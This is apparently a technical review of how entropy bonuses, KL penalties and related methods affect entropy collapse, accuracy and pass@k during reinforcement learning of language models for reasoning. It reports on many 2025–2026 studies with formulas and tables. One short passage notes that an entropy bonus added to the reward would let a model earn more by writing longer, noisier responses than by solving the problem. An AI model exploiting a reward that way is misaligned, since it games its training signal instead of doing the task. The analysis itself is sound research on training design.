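$$-0.99\ln0.99-0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{50{,}000}\approx0.16\text{ nats}.$$

That is small compared with the maximum of 10.8 nats, but it can damage a long response because nearly all of those 50,000 tokens make no sense at that point in the text. If every position has a 1% chance of producing a stray token, the chance that a 1,000-token response contains none is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%, and the average response of that length contains ten.

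Adding 0.16 nats to the distribution over a joint torque makes its standard deviation σ about 18% larger. The robot pushes a little too hard or too gently, but the errors partly cancel over successive steps, and the policy can correct its balance a hundredth of a second later. A language model can't take back a stray token and has to continue from it, though it may still recover.

Atari agents tolerated much cruder noise. Mnih and colleagues also trained Q-learning agents that still took random actions 1%, 10% or 50% of the time after the first four million frames. One wrong joystick move rarely ends a game, and with at most 18 actions, many alternatives are reasonable.

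A toy calculation shows how much the number of actions matters. Suppose one action is best and each of the $N$ others lowers the expected reward by $c$. If the policy maximizes expected reward plus β times its entropy, its total probability ε of choosing one of the others satisfies

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}=N\,e^{-c/\beta}.$$

The table gives ε for $c=0.1$, meaning that a wrong choice costs a tenth of the reward for a correct answer.

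| β | 18 actions | 50,001 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | below 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 0.007 | 0.001% | 3% |
| 0.01 | 0.08% | 69% |
| 0.02 | 10% | 99.7% |

At A3C's coefficient of 0.01, the joystick policy is almost unaffected, while the token policy is mostly noise. Doubling β from 0.005 to 0.01 changes the effect on the token policy from negligible to ruinous. The critical value of β also depends on $c$, which varies from token to token, so a coefficient that suits one position can be far too strong at another. Real training is less extreme because it may stop long before the optimum and the network can't set each token's probability independently.

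With a KL penalty instead of the entropy bonus, the reference model's odds of writing a wrong token replace $N$. The optimal policy therefore writes harmful stray tokens less often than the reference model does, regardless of vocabulary size.

If the bonus were added to the reward, as in SAC, a language model could also get more reward by writing longer, noisier responses than by solving the problem. At 0.16 nats per token and β = 0.01, a 1,000-token response would receive a bonus of 1.6, more than the reward of 1 for a correct answer. Adding the bonus to the loss, as in A3C, avoids this incentive.

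### A plain bonus in reasoning training

In 2019, Ziegler's team replaced the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, and a small GPT-2 model ended up writing gibberish. The model was trained to maximize the score from a sentiment classifier, which can't reliably judge nonsense. Training with a program that checks answers is a better test of the bonus, because the program will usually reject a response full of stray tokens.

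Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, used GRPO to train models on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with and without an entropy bonus in the objective. They sampled eight responses per problem, each up to 2,048 tokens long. Entropy collapsed under plain GRPO but rose out of control when they added the bonus. They call this rise an "entropy explosion" and blame it for unstable training.

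GRPO may make such a runaway more likely. When all eight responses to a problem are correct, every advantage is zero, so only the entropy bonus and any KL penalty still contribute to the policy objective for that problem. This happens more often as the model gets better at its training problems, leaving less reward signal to counteract the bonus.

Despite the runaway entropy, the bonus improved the results. The table shows averages over six mathematics benchmarks for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The researchers drew 8, 16 and 32 responses per problem and averaged the three results.

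| | Problems solved at least once, % | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.6 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 61.6 | 34.9 |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 65.3 | 40.8 |
| SENT, the researchers' own method | 68.6 | 44.0 |

With the entropy bonus, average accuracy was 5.9 points higher than with plain GRPO, though Cao and colleagues call it unsatisfactory. On both measures, the bonus beat three of the five more elaborate entropy methods they tested.

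This success is partly due to a weak baseline. Training with plain GRPO lowered the model's average accuracy, so the bonus may have helped mainly by preventing that damage. The gains were smaller with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where GRPO was the only other baseline without an entropy method. Averaged over the six benchmarks with 16 responses per problem, the bonus raised the share of problems solved at least once from 60.7% to 62.8%, and average accuracy from 38.7% to 39.6%. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the number solved at least once rose by one.

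The comparison shows that rising entropy doesn't always ruin accuracy, possibly because much of the added randomness fell on positions where several continuations work equally well, such as the choice between "so" and "therefore". Total entropy doesn't separate this variety from stray tokens, which is one reason later methods adjust the bonus during training or apply it only to selected tokens. The comparison includes only one version of the bonus, so it doesn't show how sensitive training is to the coefficient.

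## Why entropy collapses in reasoning training

Without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, reasoning training runs in 2025 typically lost most of their entropy within a few hundred updates, and scores levelled off soon afterwards. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) saw this in 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on mathematics and programming problems. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in score came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, these shares had reached 94% and 93%.

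For *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. When they took four updates per batch, entropy fell from about 0.37 nats per token to 0.018. If every position were a choice between two tokens, this would mean probabilities of about 88% and 12% at the start of training, and 99.7% and 0.3% at the end.

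### What the number measures

At each position, the training program computes the entropy of the next-token distribution over the whole vocabulary, then averages over the positions in responses that the current policy wrote to training prompts. Cui and colleagues average within each response first, as does *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026). Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, instead average over all tokens in a group of responses, which gives long responses more weight.

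Temperature also affects entropy, because dividing the logits by a number below 1 sharpens the distribution. A distribution over two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at temperature 1 has an entropy of 0.33 nats, which falls to 0.25 at temperature 0.85. Jin and colleagues sampled at 1 and *UloRL* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2025) at 0.85, so entropy values from different papers aren't always comparable.

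As entropy falls, responses to the same prompt become more alike. Jin and colleagues measured the share of distinct word sequences in responses to AIME 2024 problems and found that it rose and fell with entropy (average rank correlation 0.88). This gives GRPO less to learn from, since identical responses would all have an advantage of zero.

### A curve from entropy to score

Cui and colleagues found that one formula fitted the relation between validation score $R$ and entropy $H$ in all their runs without entropy control:

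$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b.$$

The two coefficients depend on the model and the training data. GRPO, RLOO and PRIME (which adds learned rewards) all produced the same curve for Qwen2.5-7B. Within the Qwen2.5 family, $a$ and $b$ changed smoothly with the logarithm of model size. A curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted the next 200 with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming.

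At $H=0$ the formula gives a ceiling of $b-a$. A run whose entropy falls from 0.37 to 0.018 nats has made 96% of the gain the formula allows, so the predicted ceiling is only slightly above the plateau. Cui and colleagues conclude that a model trades entropy for reward and that training stalls when the entropy runs out.

The good fit is weak evidence for that causal claim. Entropy and score both change quickly at first and then level off, so plotting one against the other would give a smooth curve even if neither affected the other. The early forecasts show that the relation is stable during ordinary training, but they don't show what would happen if someone kept entropy from falling.

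Jin and colleagues trained with an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below its starting value. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 20.4% to 45.4%, compared with 45.0% in the run without the bonus. Entropy ended at 0.31 nats with the bonus. At that entropy, a curve of the form Cui and colleagues use, drawn through the start and end of the run without the bonus, would have predicted an accuracy of about 25%. Losing entropy was therefore not necessary for the gain. This doesn't contradict Cui and colleagues' fit, which they claim only for training without such interventions. They also note that other models and training on old data have shown different entropy patterns.

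Lowering entropy alone can still raise scores. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, report that ten steps of minimizing entropy on a single unlabeled example matched or beat reinforcement learning on thousands of examples. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) uses negative entropy as the only reward. These results suggest that some of the early gain in ordinary runs comes from making the model more decisive, without teaching it any new mathematics.

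High entropy doesn't guarantee progress. According to *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025), raising PPO's upper clipping limit prevented entropy collapse, but performance later stalled. Between steps 80 and 200, words such as "wait" and "perhaps" gave way to rigid templates built on "so" and "let". *What Broke & Why* describes runs in which entropy stayed high while accuracy repeatedly rose and fell. The relation also varies by task. In Jin and colleagues' runs, the rank correlation between entropy and average accuracy was +0.42 on AIME 2024 and −0.89 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test unlike the training data.

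### Why rewarding likely tokens lowers entropy

The derivation starts from the entropy gradient used for the bonus, $\partial H/\partial z_k=-\pi_k(\log\pi_k+H)$. If an update changes each logit by a small amount $\Delta z_k$, the entropy changes by approximately

$$\Delta H\approx-\sum_k\pi_k(\log\pi_k+H)\,\Delta z_k=-\mathrm{Cov}_{k\sim\pi}(\log\pi_k,\Delta z_k).$$

The second step holds because the average of $\log\pi_k$ is $-H$, so the bracket measures how far a token's log-probability exceeds the average. Entropy falls when the update raises the logits of tokens that were already likely.

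A policy-gradient step with learning rate η changes the logit of token $k$, on average over the sampled token, by

$$\Delta z_k=\eta\,\pi_k\big(A_k-\mathbb{E}_\pi[A]\big)=\eta\,\pi_kA_k.$$

The last equality requires the advantages to average zero, an assumption that *CE-GPPO* (2025) states explicitly in its version of the derivation. Combining the two results gives

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{k\sim\pi}(\log\pi_k,\ \pi_kA_k).$$

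Cui and colleagues adapted this from an earlier analysis by Jiacai Liu. Suppose a policy gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so its entropy is 0.80 nats. The reward is 1 for a correct token and 0 for a wrong one. The table shows one update with a step size of η = 1, far larger than in real training.

| Correct | Advantages of A, B, C | Logit changes | New probabilities | Change in entropy | Formula |
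|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, −0.7, −0.7 | 0.21, −0.14, −0.07 | 0.76, 0.15, 0.08 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| B | −0.2, 0.8, −0.2 | −0.14, 0.16, −0.02 | 0.65, 0.25, 0.10 | +0.06 | +0.07 |
| A and B | 0.1, 0.1, −0.9 | 0.07, 0.02, −0.09 | 0.72, 0.20, 0.09 | −0.03 | −0.03 |

If only B is correct, entropy rises at first, then falls once B becomes the likely token. A policy that perfectly learns a single correct token ends with zero entropy, whichever token it favored at first.

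The case with two correct tokens is more worrying because repeated updates favour A over B, although both are right. A and B have the same advantage, but A's logit rises by 0.07 and B's by only 0.02 because the policy samples A more often. The natural policy gradient, which takes more computation and accounts for the geometry of probability distributions, changes each logit by $\eta A_k$ and would leave the ratio of their probabilities unchanged.

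### How well the formula predicts

Cui and colleagues tested the covariance formula on Qwen2.5-7B, using GRPO on fresh samples without clipping and treating each whole response as one action. The covariance and the rate at which entropy fell followed similar curves, starting high and then settling at a lower level. The covariance stayed positive throughout.

Hao and colleagues found that the covariance was a poor predictor of entropy changes at individual tokens. Across three Qwen models, its rank correlation with the true changes was between 0.04 and 0.08, compared with 0.61 to 0.72 for their formula, which uses each position's own entropy. They attribute the poor result to an assumption that all prompts in a batch have the same entropy. The two results are compatible if the covariance follows the trend of a whole run but does not reliably predict changes at individual tokens.

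The derivation also treats every logit in every context as a separate parameter, whereas a real network shares weights across contexts. Jin and colleagues found direct evidence that this sharing matters. The model's entropy on prompt tokens fell too, although training never updates the policy on those tokens, and it fell even for instruction-following prompts unrelated to the training data. With separate parameters, it would not have changed. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) drops the assumption of separate parameters and derives bounds on the entropy change that contain no covariance.

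### The part that pretraining plays

The covariance is positive when likely tokens are better than unlikely ones on average, and pretraining usually makes this true. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave its correct responses a higher average probability per token than its wrong ones. Cui and colleagues found higher covariance on easy prompts, where the model's confidence predicts success well, than on hard prompts.

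A language model starts reinforcement learning with little entropy left, and the first updates mostly reinforce its existing preferences. When a robot policy starts with random weights, its most likely torque is no better than the others, so early updates don't systematically reinforce what the policy already prefers. The policy can also shift the mean of its Gaussian output to a better torque without losing entropy. An Atari policy with random weights typically starts with nearly equal probabilities for all moves, so the covariance between a move's log-probability and its advantage is close to zero whatever the advantages are. Its entropy falls as it learns, but by then it has explored for some time.

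### Which tokens and settings drive the fall

The covariance formula describes the effect of an update without identifying the tokens or settings responsible. Hao and colleagues divide the sampled tokens into four kinds:

| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| In a correct response | entropy falls | entropy rises |
| In a wrong response | entropy rises | entropy falls |

Several explanations are claims about which of these effects dominates or what strengthens one of them. Jin and colleagues ran the widest set of tests. In the table below, each row after "four updates per batch" shows that run with one change. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

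| GRPO run | Final entropy, nats | Accuracy, % | Solved at least once in 64 attempts, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37 | 20.4 | 68.4 |
| One update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| Two updates per batch | 0.023 | 44.8 | 73.2 |
| Four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Upper clipping ε of 0.28 instead of 0.2 | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Lower clipping ε of 0.28 | 0.016 | 43.9 | 67.8 |
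| Lower clipping ε of 0.12 | 0.047 | 42.2 | 69.4 |
| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0 | 72.0 |
| Only advantages of zero or more | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 |
| Only advantages of zero or less | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 |

They attribute the collapse to tokens with positive advantages. Sampling mostly picks likely tokens, so rewarding the sampled tokens makes them even more likely, while penalizing them shifts probability to alternatives. The last two rows fit this explanation, and Hao and colleagues found the same contrast.

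The sign of the advantage alone can't explain the large difference between the runs, though. For a prompt that the model solves with probability $p$, with rewards of 0 and 1 and a baseline of $p$, the average gradient is $(1-p)\nabla p$ from correct responses alone and $p\nabla p$ from wrong responses alone. Both point in the same direction, so with fresh samples and small steps, training on either set would change the entropy on that prompt in the same direction. The difference must come from something else, such as sampling noise, the different weights on easy and hard prompts, or clipping.

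Clipping is a plausible cause of entropy collapse. Its upper limit restricts how much unlikely tokens in correct responses can gain probability, which lowers entropy, while its lower limit restricts how much unlikely tokens in wrong responses can lose probability, which raises entropy. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves these opposite effects to first order. Changing either limit moved entropy in the expected direction in experiments by Jin and by Hao and colleagues.

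Entropy can collapse without clipping. It fell in Cui's test on fresh samples, which involved no clipping, and removing the clip from Jin's four-update run raised the final entropy only from 0.018 to 0.067 nats. Clipping therefore seems to deepen a fall that would happen anyway.

Du and colleagues also trained with one update per batch, so nothing was clipped. They attribute the fall in entropy to tokens the model has already mastered, which they define as those in correct responses with a probability of at least 0.99. On Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters, entropy gradually fell in ordinary training but kept rising when they excluded these tokens.

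This result doesn't show that mastered tokens caused the fall. In a choice between two tokens, rewarding a sampled token that had a probability of 0.99 lowers entropy less than a fortieth as much as rewarding one that had a probability of 0.9. Mastered tokens are very common, so their small effects could add up. But they also occur in wrong responses, where penalizing them raises entropy. In ordinary training the two effects should largely cancel, whereas the experiment removed only the one that lowers entropy.

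Cui and colleagues attribute the collapse to a small fraction of tokens with very high covariance scores. A token's score is the product of two differences from the batch average, one in log-probability and one in advantage. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average score of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. If the average entropy is half a nat, a token with a probability of 1 is about 0.5 above the average log-probability. The largest advantage in a group of eight responses is 2.65, so that token's score can't exceed about 1.3. Scores above 5 would therefore have to come from very unlikely tokens in wrong responses, where both differences are strongly negative. The outlier account and the mastered-token account therefore involve different tokens, although both kinds can lower entropy in the same run.

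Reusing data seems to amplify whatever change in entropy is already happening. Going from one update per batch to four lowered the final entropy in Jin's experiments from 0.118 to 0.018 nats. With the higher upper clipping limit, entropy rises, and more updates made it rise faster. This may partly reflect the additional gradient steps per batch rather than the older data. The extra updates raised the reward on the training problems much more than accuracy on the benchmarks.

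Less variety in the training prompts also lowers entropy. With one update per batch, training on 616 similar problems left an entropy of 0.024 nats, compared with 0.118 for the full set. Average accuracy was slightly higher (45.1% compared with 44.1%), but the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts fell from 74.4% to 69.6%. Most of the drop in entropy came from using fewer problems rather than similar ones, since 616 problems chosen at random left 0.029 nats. Similar problems led to lower entropy than random ones at four of the five set sizes tested, but to higher entropy at 5,031 problems.

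### Many attempts and misplaced confidence

Training can raise a model's first-attempt accuracy while leaving it unable to solve some problems it could solve before. The usual test for this loss is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 5% of the time, and training changes these rates to 95% and 0%. Average accuracy rises from 17.5% to 47.5%, but pass@64 falls from about 98% to 50%.

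Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained with verifiable rewards beat their base models when each had few attempts, but the base models caught up or overtook them when allowed many. They concluded that this training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Cui and colleagues agree that performance hits such a ceiling if entropy runs out, but they attribute the ceiling to the loss of entropy rather than to an inherent limit of reinforcement learning.

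Others disputed the finding itself. Nvidia's ProRL team reported in 2025 that long training with a KL penalty and reference resets solved some tasks that the base model failed regardless of the number of attempts. Xumeng Wen and colleagues objected that pass@k counts correct answers reached by faulty reasoning, which become more likely with more attempts. They proposed counting a solution only if its reasoning is also correct.

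Jin's results suggest that the effect on pass@64 depends on the training recipe. With four updates per batch, average pass@64 in mathematics rose from 68.4% before training to 71.3%. But all of this gain came from AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems and which the researchers also used to choose the checkpoint. On the other four benchmarks, the average fell from 77.1% to 74.9%. With one update per batch, which preserved more entropy, the average on those four rose to 80.7%. On the instruction-following benchmark, pass@64 fell with both recipes, from 80.5% to 70.4% with four updates and to 72.9% with one. In Cao's experiments with a smaller distilled model, plain GRPO increased the share of problems solved at least once but lowered average accuracy, so collapse doesn't always raise accuracy while reducing that share.

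Training also damaged calibration, the match between the model's confidence and its accuracy. Jin and colleagues found that after GRPO the model gave higher probabilities to both its correct and its wrong responses, and the gap between them had narrowed. They repeated the run with entropy coefficients of −0.001, 0, 0.001 and 0.002. The lower the coefficient, the further entropy fell and the more overconfident the model became. Four settings on one model can't show whether low entropy causes the overconfidence or whether both result from reinforcing likely tokens. When the gap is narrower, a token's probability also predicts its advantage less well, which may be one reason the covariance in Cui's run declined as training went on.

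## Methods against entropy collapse

Researchers have tried to prevent entropy collapse by changing PPO's update rule, the weight of each token, the training objective or the data. Jin and colleagues compared many of these methods on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using four updates per batch and averaging scores over five mathematics benchmarks. The model's entropy started at about 0.37 nats.

| Method | Final entropy, nats | Accuracy, % | Solved at least once in 64 attempts, % |
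|---|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Clip-Higher | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 |
| Positive-Advantage Reweighting, target 0.2 | 0.187 | 45.7 | 73.2 |
| Dropping random tokens with positive advantages | 0.058 | 44.9 | 73.1 |
| Adaptive entropy bonus, target 0.2 | 0.197 | 43.1 | 72.1 |
| Adaptive entropy bonus, target 0.37 | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 |
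| Larger advantages for high-entropy tokens | 0.017 | 45.5 | 71.0 |

Final entropy varies about thirtyfold, while accuracy varies by less than 3 points.

### Changing the update rule

Clip-Higher, DAPO's higher upper limit on the probability ratio, was one of the first remedies. It raises entropy by letting unlikely tokens in correct responses gain more probability. It has no entropy target, so it can raise entropy too far. In Jin's run, entropy ended above its starting value. Du and colleagues saw entropy rise out of control when they used Clip-Higher in a system where one response could come from several successive policies. Clip-Higher has no effect when there is only one update per batch.

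*Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) describes clipping limits that change during training. After 120 steps, first-attempt accuracy was about the same as with GRPO or Clip-Higher, but the model solved more problems when given up to 32 attempts.

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, both from Cui and colleagues, limit how much the few tokens with the highest covariance scores affect training. Clip-Cov removes a small random sample of high-scoring tokens from the update. KL-Cov keeps the highest-scoring tokens in the update but adds a KL penalty to them. According to *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026), the penalty applies by default to the top 0.02% of tokens, which is 200 in a batch of a million. The very highest scores can only come from unlikely tokens in wrong responses, so KL-Cov probably works largely by keeping training from pushing the probabilities of rare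 tokens towards zero.

Both methods left about 0.2 nats of entropy in Jin's runs, and Clip-Cov solved the most problems in 64 attempts. *What Broke & Why* recommends Clip-Cov over a general entropy bonus or a looser clip, but warns that it doesn't hold entropy at a fixed level. In one series of Clip-Cov runs, scores improved early, but response length later collapsed.

### Changing the weight of each token

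Positive-Advantage Reweighting, Jin's own method, multiplies the loss of every token with a positive advantage by a weight between 0 and 1. The weight starts at 0, so the model first learns only from wrong responses. At each step, the weight rises by 0.05 if entropy is at or above the target and falls by 0.05 otherwise. The method had the best accuracy in the table, 0.7 points above GRPO. Two versions that raised the weight on a fixed schedule scored 44.9% and 45.1%, so the feedback from entropy added little accuracy.

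The row for random tokens is a control that dropped a small random subset of tokens with positive advantages. It gave almost the same accuracy as Clip-Cov but preserved less entropy and solved fewer problems in 64 attempts. Selecting tokens by covariance therefore helped preserve variety but made little difference to average accuracy.

Du and colleagues skip mastered tokens, but only in responses whose average entropy is below a target of 0.2 nats, because skipping them all the time made entropy climb. Entropy then stayed near the target on three Qwen3 models. With this rule, the 30-billion-parameter model scored 82.8% on AIME 2025, compared with 78.6% without it, and 60.2% on the harder BeyondAIME, compared with 57.1%. These are among the larger gains from entropy control, in a setup with training responses of up to 128,000 tokens, but they did not measure any other entropy method's scores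 in the same setup.

In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Shenzhi Wang and colleagues (2025) proposed training only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. They argued that a solution's direction depends on a minority of "forking" tokens, where the model could plausibly continue in several ways. Entropy is an imperfect marker of such choices. Cao and colleagues found that high-entropy tokens also include function words such as "the" and "of".

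Cao and colleagues tested this method on two models. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 43.0%, while plain GRPO lowered it to 34.9%. Entropy also fell more gradually. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method made almost no difference to accuracy (38.8% compared with 38.7%).

### Changing the objective

A fixed entropy coefficient tends to be either too weak to matter or strong enough to make entropy run away. Jujie He and colleagues therefore adjusted the coefficient while training Skywork-OR1, an open reasoning model from 2025. If $H_k$ is the entropy at step $k$ and $\bar H$ the target, the coefficient is

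$$\alpha_k=\begin{cases}c_k & \text{if } H_k<\bar H\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad c_{k+1}=\begin{cases}c_k+s & \text{if } H_k<\bar H\\ c_k-s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Soft actor-critic (SAC) also sets a fixed entropy target and adjusts the coefficient to reach it. *PAEC* (2026) cites SAC's temperature updates as the precedent for adaptive coefficients. SAC changes its coefficient in proportion to the gap between entropy and target, whereas Skywork-OR1's rule uses a fixed step $s$ and switches the bonus off above the target.

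An entropy target is easier to choose than a coefficient, but the choice still matters. Jin and colleagues set the target to the model's starting entropy of 0.37 nats, measured on 1,000 training prompts, and also tried 0.2. Accuracy was 2.3 points lower with the 0.2 target, a bigger difference than most of those between methods in the table.

An adaptive coefficient doesn't solve the problem of stray tokens, because the bonus still rewards spreading probability across all 50,000 or so alternatives. Han Shen's AEnt (2025) computes the bonus over a smaller set of likely tokens, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to one. In the earlier toy calculation with 50,001 tokens, a coefficient of 0.01 put 69% of the probability on wrong tokens. With 20 tokens, the same coefficient puts less than 0.1% on them. PAEC instead applies the bonus only at selected positions in the response.

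Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, reward the model for responses it finds surprising. CDE stands for curiosity-driven exploration, and its measure of surprise is the average negative log-probability of the tokens in a response:

$$B=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(y_t\mid s_t),\qquad \tilde r=r+\omega\,\min\!\Big(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\,\alpha B\Big).$$

The cap $|r|/\kappa$ keeps the bonus smaller than the reward itself. An entropy bonus at a given position is the same whichever token the model picks, but $B$ depends on the tokens actually written. An unusual correct response therefore earns more than a familiar one, and if wrong answers have a negative reward, a confident mistake costs more than a hesitant one. (If wrong answers earn 0, the cap removes their bonus altogether.)

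On Qwen3-4B-Base, the bonus raised GRPO's average over four mathematics benchmarks from 48.2% to 50.6%. The gain depended on switching the bonus off later in training. With a constant weight $\omega$, entropy kept fluctuating and the score was 48.2%, the same as without the bonus. Reducing the weight gradually gave 48.7% or 49.7%, depending on the schedule, and the best result came from holding it high and then cutting it abruptly.

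Dai and colleagues also tried to adapt count-based exploration, a control technique that rewards visits to rarely seen states. They converted each response into a hash code and counted how often each code occurred, but most responses received the same or neighbouring codes. They instead trained several value heads on one network and rewarded tokens where the heads' estimates differed. With 16 heads, PPO's average rose from 46.5% to 48.6%, while two heads gave 46.6%. In theory, the estimates differ on unfamiliar text because each head is trained on a different part of the data. But training every head on all the data worked about as well, so the theory may not explain the gain.

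Other evidence on such rewards is less favourable. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) added a novelty bonus to DAPO's reward and repeated each run with three seeds. The bonus lowered average accuracy in mathematics at every weight tested, from 0.25 to 2. However, a student model trained with the help of this exploring policy did not show this drop, and it beat plain DAPO at several of the weights.

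### Changing the data and the sampling

Raising the sampling temperature immediately makes responses more varied, but training can undo the effect. If the model's logits double, sampling at temperature 2 gives the same distribution that temperature 1 gave before. A higher temperature therefore delays collapse without removing its cause. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports that runs at three temperatures all collapsed to short responses, although the reward itself favoured low entropy, which made collapse harder to prevent.

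Harder prompts also help against entropy collapse, because on easy problems the model's most likely tokens are usually right, so rewarding correct answers sharpens the distribution quickly. SENT, from Cao and colleagues, therefore orders the training problems from easy to hard. It measures difficulty by semantic entropy, the entropy over final answers instead of tokens. If a model's responses to a problem give three different answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the semantic entropy is 1.04 nats, regardless of how the responses are worded.

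SENT trains on the easier half of the training data first, then on the harder half. Token entropy fell quickly in the first stage and rose again in the second. SENT also adds a KL penalty on the 80% of tokens with the lowest entropy. The penalty's coefficient is 0.5 for most of these tokens and 2 for the few with the highest covariance. The table shows what each part contributed on the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over six benchmarks with 16 responses per problem.

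| Version | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 35.4 |
| Easy-to-hard order only | 42.1 |
| KL penalties only | 43.3 |
| Both (SENT) | 43.8 |

Either the ordering or the penalties alone gives most of the gain, and adding the ordering to the penalties contributes only half a point. The gain may have more to do with preserving the original model's behaviour than with entropy. Training cut responses off at 2,048 tokens, which is short for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The model's test responses averaged about 2,500 tokens after plain GRPO, compared with 4,100 after SENT. A strong pull towards the original model would preserve its longer reasoning.

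*Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* describes Entrocraft, which rejects some sampled responses to shift the balance of positive and negative advantages. This makes entropy follow a curve chosen in advance. The paper reports that Entrocraft scores better than other entropy-preserving methods.

### Why some methods miss

Hao and colleagues argue that most of these methods control entropy unreliably because they ignore some of the factors that determine how a token changes it. Their estimate of a sampled token's effect is

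$$\Omega\propto-\frac{A}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\,\pi(1-\pi)\,(\log\pi+H),$$

or zero if PPO clips the token. Here $A$ is the advantage, π the token's probability and $H$ the entropy at that position. The sign changes at $\pi=e^{-H}$, the same threshold that decides which logits an entropy bonus raises.

Suppose a correct response contains a token with a probability of 0.2. If a single alternative has the other 0.8, the entropy is 0.50 nats and the threshold is 0.61, so rewarding the token evens out the distribution and raises entropy. If eight alternatives have 0.1 each, the entropy is 2.16 nats and the threshold is 0.11, so rewarding the same token lowers entropy. A rule based only on advantage and probability treats both cases the same.

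Some methods give high-entropy tokens larger advantages to encourage exploration. Updates on these tokens change entropy the most, in either direction, so once entropy is falling, the larger advantages make it fall faster. Hao and colleagues saw this with two such methods. In Jin's comparison, the one method of this kind tested ended with slightly less entropy than plain GRPO.

Their own method, STEER, computes Ω for every token and reduces the token's weight as $|\Omega|$ grows, down to a minimum of 0.7. It restrains increases in entropy as well as decreases. When the researchers removed almost all clipping, entropy collapsed under GRPO and rose uncontrollably with an entropy bonus, but settled at a steady level with STEER. In nine comparisons on programming tasks, STEER beat GRPO by 0.5 to 2.5 points.

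### Several methods in one setup

Three teams each re-ran several earlier methods alongside their own, which is a better test than the original reports. The table shows average accuracy in percent. The benchmarks differ, so scores are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Jin, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hao, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hao, Qwen2.5-14B | Cao, distilled 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.4 | 21.2 | 20.6 | 37.8 |
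| Plain GRPO | 45.0 | 44.2 | 42.9 | 34.9 |
| Clip-Higher | 44.0 | 44.7 | – | – |
| Clip-Cov | 45.0 | 45.7 | 41.2 | 41.9 |
| KL-Cov | 43.5 | 44.4 | – | 40.6 |
| High-entropy tokens only | – | 44.8 | – | 43.0 |
| Larger advantages for high-entropy tokens | 45.5 | 45.1 | 41.0 | 38.2 |
| Entropy bonus, fixed coefficient | – | 44.5 | – | 40.8 |
| The team's own method | 45.7 | 48.6 | 45.2 | 44.0 |

Each team's method ranks first in that team's columns, which should make readers cautious, since a team usually knows how to tune its own method better than the others. STEER has the clearest lead, but the other two comparisons don't include it.

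The older methods show no consistent gain in accuracy. Clip-Higher and KL-Cov score below GRPO in the first column and above it in the second, even though both columns use the same model. Clip-Cov was the best of the older methods in Hao and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter runs but fell 1.7 points below GRPO at 14 billion. They also tested OPO, which changes the baseline and isn't designed to control entropy. It scored 46.4% on the smaller model, better than every entropy method except STEER, and tied with GRPO on the larger one. The large gains in the last column partly reflect recovery from the damage GRPO did.

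The evidence is stronger for gains on repeated attempts. In Jin's runs, every method that preserved entropy solved more mathematics problems in 64 attempts than plain GRPO with four updates per batch. STEER also did best on AIME with 256 to 1,024 attempts. However, plain GRPO with one update per batch scored 74.4% in Jin's runs, and only Clip-Cov clearly beat that. On programming and instruction following, none of the entropy methods matched plain GRPO's average, either in accuracy or in problems solved at least once.

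### The case for lower entropy

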